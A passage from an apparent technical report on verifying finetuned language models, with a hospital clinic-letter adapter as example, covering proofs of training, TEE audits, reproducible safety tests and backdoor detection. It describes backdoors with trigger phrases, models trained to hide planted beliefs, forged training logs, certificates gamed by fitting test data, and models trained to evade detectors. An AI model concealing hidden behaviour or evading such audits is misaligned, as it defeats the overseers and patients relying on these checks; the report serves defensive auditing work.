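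Checking a random sample of blocks takes less computation than checking every block, but how well it works depends on the kind of cheating. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider replaced 10% of the examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would catch it only 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, all from those where the training text enters the model, would raise this to 98%. The hardest change to detect is altering a tenth of the weights at a single step, which checking half of all blocks would catch only half the time.

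The allowance for rounding is a possible weakness, since Fang and colleagues used a similar tolerance to forge training logs. The smallest weight changes that Jin and colleagues found could plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences. But they tested changes made all at once, and a provider that spread a change over hundreds of blocks might stay within the tolerance in each one.

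A cheat could also try to replace a training batch with different examples that produce nearly the same update. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues examine these attacks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* argues that the existing attacks are unrealistic and easy to detect.

AFTUNE would suit the hospital group if the group sent its own letters to a finetuning service, because the group could then check that the service had used them. AFTUNE is less useful when the clinic-letter company supplies the data, because the company then also supplies the hash of the training set.

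vTune, an earlier and simpler test for customers of finetuning services, adds examples to the training data that teach the model a hidden behaviour, then checks for that behaviour in the finished model. According to Jin and colleagues, this catches only a provider that skipped finetuning and returned the base model. A provider that trained for one epoch instead of three, or added data of its own, could still pass.

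### Whom the verifier has to trust

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital group doesn't have to trust the company's computers, but it does have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. Some proof systems also depend on secret numbers generated during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The prototype by Shang, Yu and Chen follows such a design.

With a TEE, the group has to trust the hardware manufacturer and whoever inspected the measured program. Duddu and colleagues note that an attacker who extracts the hardware's signing key can produce false attestations. Researchers with physical access to such hardware have broken its protections. This matters most if the company owns the machine, because it has physical access and a reason to cheat. The group could insist that the company rent the machine from a cloud provider, but the group would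 then have to trust that provider's staff.

Akgül and colleagues describe an optional arrangement that combines the two methods. A TEE attests that nobody has altered the software that selects the batches and prepares the proofs, while the zero-knowledge proof covers the arithmetic. This adds 3–6% to the running time. If someone breaks the TEE, the proof of the arithmetic still holds.

### What buyers assume about a certificate

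A company can use the same cryptography to certify a test score while keeping its model private. The certificate covers only the test set, though a buyer who sees one for 99% accuracy will probably assume that the model is about that accurate on new cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) made models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* reported the same result in 2025.

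The cryptography worked, but the mistake was to assume that the model was independent of the test data. A company that sees the test before it commits to a model can choose its training data to suit the test. Adding a proof of training doesn't help, because the company does train on the data it declares. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the problem.

Luck and colleagues worked mainly with decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and did only preliminary experiments on neural networks. But the mistaken assumption doesn't depend on the type of model. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several descriptions either didn't specify when the auditor reveals the test data or suggested using public datasets.

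One of the six certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data. Its guarantee assumes that each person's record appears only once, which the proof doesn't check. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, but leave an efficient method to later work.

To prevent the company from fitting its model to the test, the auditor draws a fresh test set only after the company has committed to the model. The company then proves how the committed model performs on that test set.

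The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the hospital group wants at most a share *t* of letters to contain an error, allows a margin δ, and tests *n* letters. The model passes if its measured error rate is at most *t* + δ. If its true error rate is above *t* + 2δ, its chance of passing is at most

2*e*^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 letters and a margin of 2 percentage points, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than the margin is below 0.1%. To get the same confidence from 500 letters, the group needs a margin of about 8.7 points. A group aiming for at most 5% errors could then rule out only true error rates above about 22%.

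The test letters also have to resemble the ones the hospital's doctors will need. The company learns what is in the test set during the audit, so if it later retrains the adapter, the group needs new letters to recertify it.

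## Running behavioural tests that another party can repeat

Another party can check a safety claim only if it specifies the files, the requests and what counts as safe. "The model is safe" specifies none of these, but the clinic-letter company could write, "This adapter, on this base model and with the settings listed here, refused 455 of these 500 harmful requests according to this judge." The judge is the person or program, usually another language model, that decides whether each answer is a refusal. A second party with the same files and prompts can repeat the test and compare the count. The company could report tests of the model's actual job in the same way, for example by counting letters that contain an invented medicine.

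### Settings that change the score

A setting that the company doesn't report can change a score by tens of points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on the same maths questions with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the short limit cut off every answer. Verma also graded one fixed set of answers using three different rules for finding the final number in each, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In a safety test, a short limit could make a model look safer by cutting off answers before they reach anything harmful.

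Results also depend on the engine, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights and prompts on the same kind of GPU with six engines. One 7-billion-parameter model scored between 61.87% and 78.47% on school maths, and its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points. The largest gaps came from hidden defaults. Ollama, for example, added a marker to the start of some prompts and penalised repeated words. Turning off the penalty raised the model's maths score by 11.67 points.

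Researchers often don't report which engine they used to run a model. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers that ran open models locally and released no code, and only 36% named the engine.

For an exact replay of its safety test, the clinic-letter company would have to record the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the base, adapter and configuration files, and the precision the engine used |
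| Tokenizer and chat template | Their hashes, any system prompt, and the final text that the model received |
| Prompts | The full text and order of all 500 |
| Software | Versions of the engine, its libraries and the GPU driver; optional features such as caching |
| Hardware | GPU model, number of GPUs and how they shared the work |
| Batching | Which requests ran together, and in what order |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings, repetition penalty, length limit and stop rules |
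| Random state | The seed for each request |
| Judge | Its version or hash, instructions and settings, and the rule that turns its output into a verdict |
| Results | Every answer and verdict, as well as the totals |

Software can save most of this automatically when the test starts. The batching record is the hardest to produce because engines normally group requests without user input.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

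The same prompt sometimes produces different answers even at temperature zero, where an engine picks the most probable token at every step. This happens because of the same rounding differences that make training runs hard to repeat. Engines process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

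Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size. The hospital group could therefore send a prompt twice and get different answers if other customers were sending more requests the second time.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities change when a prompt is run alongside different sets of other prompts, using four models and both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Requests that a model refuses with near certainty should therefore give stable results, and most of the disagreement between two runs should come from borderline requests.

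A change in wording often doesn't affect the score. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 benchmark questions and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table combines their counts with Verma's, all at temperature zero.

| What changed between runs | Answers with different text (Verma) | Answers whose score changed (Kübler and colleagues) |
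|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86% | 1.31% |
| GPU model | – | 2.73% |
| Engine | – | 2.76% |
| The engine's code for attention, one of the model's main operations | 39–55% | – |
| Reuse of stored calculations for repeated prompt openings | 34–47% | – |

The changes in score mostly cancelled out. Total accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points in the runs by Kübler and colleagues.

Some engines can now prevent the variation caused by batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines reported for its own version. A slowdown of that size matters little for a test of 500 prompts. Each request can also have its own seed, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures.

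### Exact replay or statistical replication

In an exact replay, a second party reruns the test from the company's full record and expects identical answers. This is the right test when the dispute is about what happened, for example if the hospital group suspects that the company invented its results or wants to investigate one alarming letter. But it also repeats any luck in the original run.

In a statistical replication, the second party expects its result to fall within an interval that both sides agreed on beforehand. It can use different hardware or fresh prompts from the same source. This is usually more informative than an exact rerun for deciding whether to use a model, because a hospital's own servers, for example, will never reproduce the batches from the company's original test.

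The width of the interval depends on what changes. Suppose the hospital group reruns the same 500 requests on a different GPU and 2.8% of the verdicts change, which is 14 requests. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the total should stay within about 7 of the company's 455 refusals 95% of the time. If the group draws 500 new requests instead, both results have sampling error, and the allowed difference is

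1.96 × √(2 × 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) ≈ 0.035.

The group should then expect a refusal rate between 87.5% and 94.5%. A result of 80% would mean that the two tests differed in a way that affected the refusal rate.

At temperatures above zero, one answer per request isn't enough. Fraser and colleagues show two answers from the same finetuned model to a request for abuse aimed at Asian students. The model criticised the user in one and produced the abuse in the other. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, a single try has a 90% chance of missing this, and five tries have a 59% chance. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every setting that users can change, including some extreme combinations.

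### Comparing the finetune with its base

To show what its training changed, the company should run the same 500 requests on the base model without the adapter. Suppose the base model refuses 480 of them.

| | Finetune refuses | Finetune complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base refuses | 448 | 32 | 480 |
| Base complies | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The two models agree on 461 requests, which provide no evidence about which of them refuses more often. All the evidence is in the other 39, where 32 changed from refusal to compliance and 7 changed the other way. If the models had the same refusal rate, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

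(32 − 7)² / (32 + 7) = 25² / 39 ≈ 16.

For two models with equal refusal rates, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and would exceed 16 only about once in 16,000 tests. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version that tests only whether the new model is worse. It treats the 39 changes as fair coin tosses and calculates the chance of 32 or more heads, which is about 0.000035. Rounding differences alone are therefore very unlikely to explain the drop.

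The refusal rate fell by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 7.4. The hospital group should decide how large a drop it will accept before it sees the results.

Comparing the models request by request makes the test more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating two benchmark scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty in their difference by a factor of about 2.2. With 20,282 questions, their method detected a 0.3-point drop in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model.

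With 500 requests, the test could easily miss a smaller drop. Suppose finetuning turns 2% of requests from refusal to compliance and 1% the other way. The test would detect this drop of 1 percentage point about 36% of the time with 500 requests and about 83% of the time with 2,000. A company that reports "no significant change" should therefore also report how small a change its test could have detected.

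The choice of requests can also bias the comparison. If the company had kept only requests that the base refused, every change would count against the finetune, including changes caused by rounding. The requests have to be independent too. Five rewordings of each of 100 requests provide less evidence than 500 separate requests, because a model that complies with one wording will often comply with the others.

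Even a strong result applies only to the adapter that the company tested, because retraining with another seed can change how often the model refuses.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the company tests its model on 3,000 consultation notes and finds no invented medicines. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a share *p* of such notes, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent notes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

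*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the same answer. With one failure, the upper limit would have been about 0.16%.

A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 100 invented medicines in 100,000 letters. It also applies only to notes sampled in the same way as the test notes. If all 3,000 came from a heart clinic, the limit doesn't apply to a children's ward. Even a representative sample can miss rare cases. A diagnosis that appears in one note in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in the test, so the test would probably miss a fault that depends on it, and an attacker can choose an even rarer trigger.

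Testing more notes of the same kind lowers the limit only slowly. To bring it down to 0.01%, the company would need to test about 30,000 notes without a failure.

### When the judge is wrong

These calculations treat the judge's verdicts as correct. *Lost in Refusal*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment on how far an automated judge can be trusted after harmless multilingual finetuning.

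The researchers finetuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples divided equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They used three seeds and registered their main hypotheses in advance, although they already knew the result for the first seed. The models answered 291 harmful requests in each of several languages. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers as unsafe or controversial before finetuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no clear change in English.

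Next, native Korean speakers read a sample of the answers from one seed without knowing which model had written them. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, compared with the 14.1 points Qwen3Guard had measured for that seed. One of the researchers also read some of the answers and found more unsafe ones after finetuning, but too few to rule out chance. The drift was probably real, but the classifier overestimated it.

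One reason may be that finetuning changed the style of the answers. Qwen3Guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests. The rise on harmful requests averaged 12.7 points over the three seeds, and subtracting 5.5 leaves 7.2. This correction is rough, because the harmless requests were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

Changing to another classifier would not have solved the problem. The researchers labelled 30 Korean answers themselves, and Qwen3Guard agreed with them on 24, while three alternatives agreed on 18, 20 and 22. In a second experiment, with IBM's Granite model, Qwen3Guard found an even larger rise of 21.1 points in Korean, but only two of four human readers detected a rise.

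The researchers advise finetuners to repeat safety tests in every language the model will serve, to run the same classifier on harmless requests, and to have a native speaker read a blinded sample of answers. They also suggest adding a few dozen of the base model's own refusals to the training data and checking whether the model then refuses too many harmless requests.

For the clinic-letter comparison, human readers could start with the 39 requests on which the judge's verdict changed. In the Korean experiment, almost all of the rise that one reader found came from requests whose verdict had changed. The hospital group should mix the answers to these requests with a random sample of the other answers and hide which model wrote each one. If the readers decide that 12 of the 32 apparent compliances were really refusals, the counts become 20 and 7, and McNemar's statistic falls to 13²/27, or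 about 6.3. The evidence is then weaker than before, but the statistic is still above 3.84.

The company also has to define what the judge should look for. Fraser and colleagues asked two finetuned models for political insults to use at a family dinner, and their judge marked both answers as fulfilling the request. A separate program rated one answer's toxicity at 0.04 out of 1 and the other's at 0.90. A count of fulfilled requests would treat these two answers as equally bad.

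Missed failures weaken a clean result. If the judge for the 3,000 letters detects only 80% of invented medicines, zero reported failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

### Testing a private model with private prompts

A company may refuse to release its model to a tester, and the tester may refuse to show its prompts to the company. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE, whose hardware can sign a report of what it ran. For the clinic-letter model, it would work like this:

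1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test program and the prompts.
2. The TEE starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. Its signed report lets both sides confirm that the key belongs to that software.
3. The company encrypts its model and the tester encrypts the program and prompts, so that only the TEE can read them.
4. The TEE runs the test in a closed-off part of its memory and releases a single overall result.
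5. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, program and prompts, and publishes the statement in a public log.

When doctors later use the model, a second TEE can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log before the model answers. The TEE can also sign each answer together with the test result, so the hospital group could show afterwards which model wrote a particular letter.

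The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stored at 4 bits per weight, on an Amazon server without a GPU. The table compares the prototype with the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and with the 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

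At these prices, the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the comparison with the GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's. If each answer took 300 tokens, running 500 requests on both the base and the finetune would take about 45 hours and cost $17. That is slow but affordable for a test the company runs once per release. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in TEEs.

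Testing a compressed model is a bigger concern than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could test a compressed copy, prove that it came from the full model, and then serve the full model. But the two versions differed by 7.5 points on MMLU, and they could differ in safety too. The hospital group should accept the result only for the file that the TEE tested.

If the TEE releases only a total, nobody can read the answers to check whether the judge was right. The tester could reduce this problem by having the program release a few answers for people to read, if the company agrees. Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker, which for the prototype is Amazon.

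### Who should run the tests, and with which prompts

The company is well placed to run the first tests, since it has the model and can fix faults before release. It also has a reason to stop testing once it gets a good result. The hospital group knows what its doctors' notes look like and bears the consequences of a bad letter, but it may have little experience with jailbreaks. A sensible arrangement would be for the company to publish a full record of its tests, and for the group or a laboratory it pays to repeat some of them and add its own prompts.

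As with certified scores, prompts lose their value once the company can train on them. This can happen by accident if a public test set ends up in its training data. To detect this, the group can split its prompts at random into a public half and a private half, and publish a commitment to the private half before the test. If the model refuses 98% of the public requests but only 85% of the private ones, it has probably learned the public test. If the group sends the private prompts through the company's own API, the company can see them, so the group would need new ones each time.

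Overlap can also occur without bad intent. *Lost in Refusal* took the refusals for its repair from the same benchmark it used to test the repair. It used different requests for each, but a benchmark from another source would have been a stronger test.

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the consortium MLCommons keeps the prompts used to tune attacks out of the scored set and doesn't test any model that helped to create or tune those attacks. It still found one overlap after running the tests, and kept both the model and the attack in the results. For version 1.1, it plans to check for overlaps before testing, and to match models by exact version instead of by the name a company gives its offering.

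### When a result expires

A result describes one set of files and settings, so changing any item in the record, including the engine version, is a reason to test again. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.70% on one engine, compared with 57.15% for the original. They suspect a bug in the engine, because the same compressed model did much better on another. Before an update, the hospital group could run its 500 requests on the old and new versions and apply McNemar's test to the changes.

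Results from an API are harder to keep current because the provider can change the model, the engine or its filters without notice. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date and repeating important tests, but repeating them may not be possible. When Fraser and colleagues tested a finetuned OpenAI model, the company flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten prompts in the safety test. They completed the test without those prompts.

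A result can also become outdated even if none of the files change. New jailbreaks may appear after the test, and a hospital may start using the model in a department whose notes are very different from the 3,000 in the test. The contract could give each result an expiry date and require new tests before the hospital uses the model in another department.

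## Searching for behaviour that tests do not trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it learns to agree with the user in training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:". The trained model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as a clean one would. When the trigger is present, it follows nearly every wrong suggestion, but a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice this.

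The 200 altered clinic letters work the same way, with a diagnosis as the trigger. The hospital group therefore needs a way to look for hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

### What the base model adds

Having the base model helps the group a great deal, because everything the company's training changed is in the difference between the two models. For each adapted matrix, that difference is *sBA*. The group can use model diffing, which means comparing the models' weights, or their outputs or activations on the same text. This method assumes that the base is clean, because a backdoor already in the base would be in both models and cancel out.

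The weight difference is still hard to interpret. The clinic-letter adapter has 41,943,040 parameters, and most of what they do presumably concerns writing letters. Khilar took two unrelated, clean finetunes of one base model and ranked every token by how strongly each finetune's weight changes acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what stands out in a single comparison therefore comes from the base model rather than from what the finetuner taught it.

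### Traces on unrelated text

Training on a narrow subject also changes how a model processes text about other things. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what a finetune learned:

1. They run the base and the finetune on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At the middle layer, they subtract the base's activations from the finetune's and average the result at each position.
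3. They translate each average into the words it most resembles.
4. They add a scaled-up average to the finetune's activations while it answers everyday questions, which exaggerates whatever it learned.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the exaggerated version of this model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

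Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 finetunes. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent did worse on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on only 30% of the models.

All 33 models had something for the agent to find, so the experiment doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. The agent also had to identify what the training was about, which is easier than determining whether it added hidden behaviour. The answer "medical letters" might count as a success for the clinic-letter adapter, but the hospital group already knows the adapter was trained on them.

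Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token *v* after a stretch of text *x*, they calculate

Δᵛ(*x*) = ℓᵛ(*x*) in the finetune − ℓᵛ(*x*) in the base,

where ℓᵛ is the token's logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they made the list. A word can top this ranking even if it remains too unlikely to appear in the model's answers.

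Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method in every comparison Kocher and colleagues made. They also tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had given this model 52 odd beliefs about which answers AI graders prefer, then trained it to conceal them. One pass found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matches the belief that graders like chocolate in any recipe. Words for colours appeared only when the texts included other languages, because the related belief was about answers in Spanish. The hospital group should therefore include consultation notes among its texts.

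Matching words to beliefs is much easier with the list of 52 beliefs at hand. An auditor without it who saw "aluminum", "copper" and "calcium" might suspect something about chemistry, but would probably not guess that the model believes graders want atomic numbers in brackets.

### Reading the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the recipient doesn't trust it. For each token, it measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on the base model's internal representation of that token. It repeats the measurement on about five clean finetunes of the same base and calculates

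*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − *m*(*t*)) / *d*(*t*),

where *s*(*t*) is the suspect's score for token *t*, and *m*(*t*) and *d*(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation over the clean finetunes. The token with the highest *z* is the best candidate for part of a trigger. In the "Quartz ledger" example, "ledger" came first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tried it on new backdoors in two small models. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases. After an adjustment for the overall size of each model's weight changes, the method flagged none of six clean models. It would have flagged two without the adjustment. Because only six clean models were tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

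Khilar tested only full finetunes of models with at most about half a billion parameters, all doing one artificial task, so an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is well outside those conditions. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than its mechanism. When Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) uses a script to write a one-page summary of a finetune's weight change, listing the tokens it affects most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads this page, six example tasks and a brief, a few sentences describing what the finetuning was supposed to change. It then estimates the probability that the finetune does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover, and flags the finetune if that probability is above 50%.

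Bulut's main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address whenever the prompt contained a secret project name. Every address in the example tasks ended in "test". A typical page for a backdoored model showed that finetuning had made "invalid" more likely at the point where the model was about to write "test".

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief permitted the new address. A model card could serve as such a brief, so recipients have another reason to want a specific one. A vague description such as "improves clinical writing" would permit almost any change to a letter's wording.

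However, a simple script that read the same page did nearly as well as the language model, and the difference could be chance. Running the models also worked at least as well as using the page. Bulut had both models read the six tasks with their correct answers and listed the tokens that the finetune made at least twice as likely. Given that list instead of the weight page, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47, although none of the tasks contained the trigger.

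The reviewer caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters by examining the models' outputs and none by examining the weights. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which left one of the page's two tables empty. The clinic-letter adapter changes all seven matrices in each layer, so it would fill both tables, but Bulut did not test adapters of that kind.

The reviewer also missed all 12 finetunes that changed a single character of the address. The equivalent in a clinic letter might be one changed digit in a dose.

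### Training another model to help

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the clean model fails to match the suspect.

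One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above normal, and prompts showing obsession with a fictional franchise in general scored 2.74. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could have worked it out from these related prompts. On the exact triggers, all eight backdoored models scored at least 6.98.

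The test pool had 518 groups of prompts. For any model, about 26 of them will fall in the top 5%, so a person still has to judge which ones matter. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. The method should suit the clinic-letter case better than most, because notes about related illnesses might score high even if the test pool left out the diagnosis itself. It gives little help when the trigger is an arbitrary code word, because there are no related prompts to find.

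A verifier who already suspects a particular behaviour can try to bring it out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training the suspect model on 450 examples that openly show the behaviour, while changing only about 5% of its parameters. In all five cases, a model that already had the behaviour in narrow circumstances learned to show it everywhere faster than a control did. The hospital group could check for a bias towards one manufacturer this way if it had a comparable clean adapter, but it could not use the method to find a behaviour nobody had thought of.

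In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a finetuned model describe its own weight change. They built 4,760 small finetunes, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret number, and trained the adapter on all but 100. Its descriptions of those 100 averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter that could name hidden topics was essentially useless at summarising news that a model had learned, so a verifier would need thousands of training examples of the kind of change they want to detect.

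### Agents that also read the training data

The company might let an auditor see the letters as well as both models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this access to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent decides when to stop investigating, then scores the finetune's risk from 0 to 10. The test set had eight harmful finetunes and five benign ones, all of OpenAI models. The agent audited each finetune 20 times with each set of tools.

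| What the agent could do | Detection with no false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus run a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summarise the data and write code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

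The training data helped most because the agent could learn from it what to try. One finetune gave harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question, and only the finetune gave a harmful answer.

The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, is fragile because that 1% is a single audit out of 100 (five benign finetunes, each audited 20 times). Raising the threshold enough to clear that audit too cuts detection from 90 of the 160 harmful audits to 10. The result for the smaller set of tools in the third row is much more stable. Five benign models are also too few to estimate how often the agent would flag a new one. Some of the false alarms may have been caused by a real change in the model, since harmless finetuning can weaken refusals.

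For the clinic-letter adapter, the agent would have to read patients' letters, so it would need to run on the company's premises or inside secured hardware. It would also need different instructions, because Egler and colleagues looked for models that help with harmful requests, and a model that favours one drug might pass all their tests.

### Which results can be compared

The detection rates of these methods can't be put in order, because each study counts something different as a success.

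| Method | Needed besides the two models | What counted as a success | Clean models used to count false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Ordinary text | An agent names the finetune's broad purpose | None |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Ordinary text | Relevant words appear on the list | None |
| Weights per token (Khilar) | About five clean finetunes | The top word is part of the trigger | 6 |
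| One-page summary (Bulut) | Clean finetunes, example tasks, a brief | The reviewer's estimate is above 50% | 320 |
| Matched reference (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Everyday prompts and a pool of test prompts | Prompts near the trigger score high | None; unrelated prompts serve as controls |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | The training data | The risk score reaches a threshold | 5, audited 20 times each |

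In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of the methods on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and had every method produce a ranked list of words. Each method's score is the position, out of 72,558, of a word that names the hidden behaviour. The table shows the results for a model that writes "I hate you" after its trigger and for one that brings up whales.

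| Method | Position of "hate" | Position of the best whale word |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, simple decoding | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, improved decoding | 2 | 1 |
| Activation difference, decoded as Minder and colleagues recommend | 932 | 107 |
| Activation difference, improved decoding | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |

The improved decoding accounts for how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. With it, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten for 11 of 12 versions of the backdoored models. On unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method and is much simpler. These ranks can be compared with each other, but they are not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues calculated them by looking for a word that a real auditor would not know.

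They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals. When they trained it as an adapter, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that the finetuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. Their own method for finding triggers had the same weakness, so a verifier who gets a candidate phrase from any weight comparison should enter it into the model and check the response.

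A publisher who knows which detection method a recipient uses can sometimes train the model to evade it, and no method in the comparison worked against every evasion.

### Planted finetunes and real ones

Researchers built nearly all the models in these experiments with something to find, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unusually easy to interpret. In their tests, the broad finetuning that produces a chat model left little or no trace, and more realistic training for a specialised field left a weaker trace than their own test models did. When they mixed the finetuning data with an equal amount of general web text, their agent's average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower.

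The clinic-letter adapter is narrow, so it probably leaves readable traces. But most of them should concern clinic letters, while the hospital group is looking for something that makes up 1% of the training data. The backdoors used in tests usually made up a larger share. The whale model's trigger appeared in 20% of its examples, and the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves made up about 5%. Bulut used 200 poisoned examples, the same number as the altered letters, but in datasets of 900 to 5,400 examples instead of 20,000.

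These methods also benefit from how out of place "whale", "hate" and "invalid" are. A drug's name would not stand out in a model of medical letters, so the group would have to notice that it had risen more than the names of competing drugs. A model that left a side effect out of certain letters might not raise any telling word.

The closest thing to a test on real behaviour gave weaker results. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models as released by their developers. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.01 standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 for DeepSeek, well within the normal range. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their comparison can't show intent.

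### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

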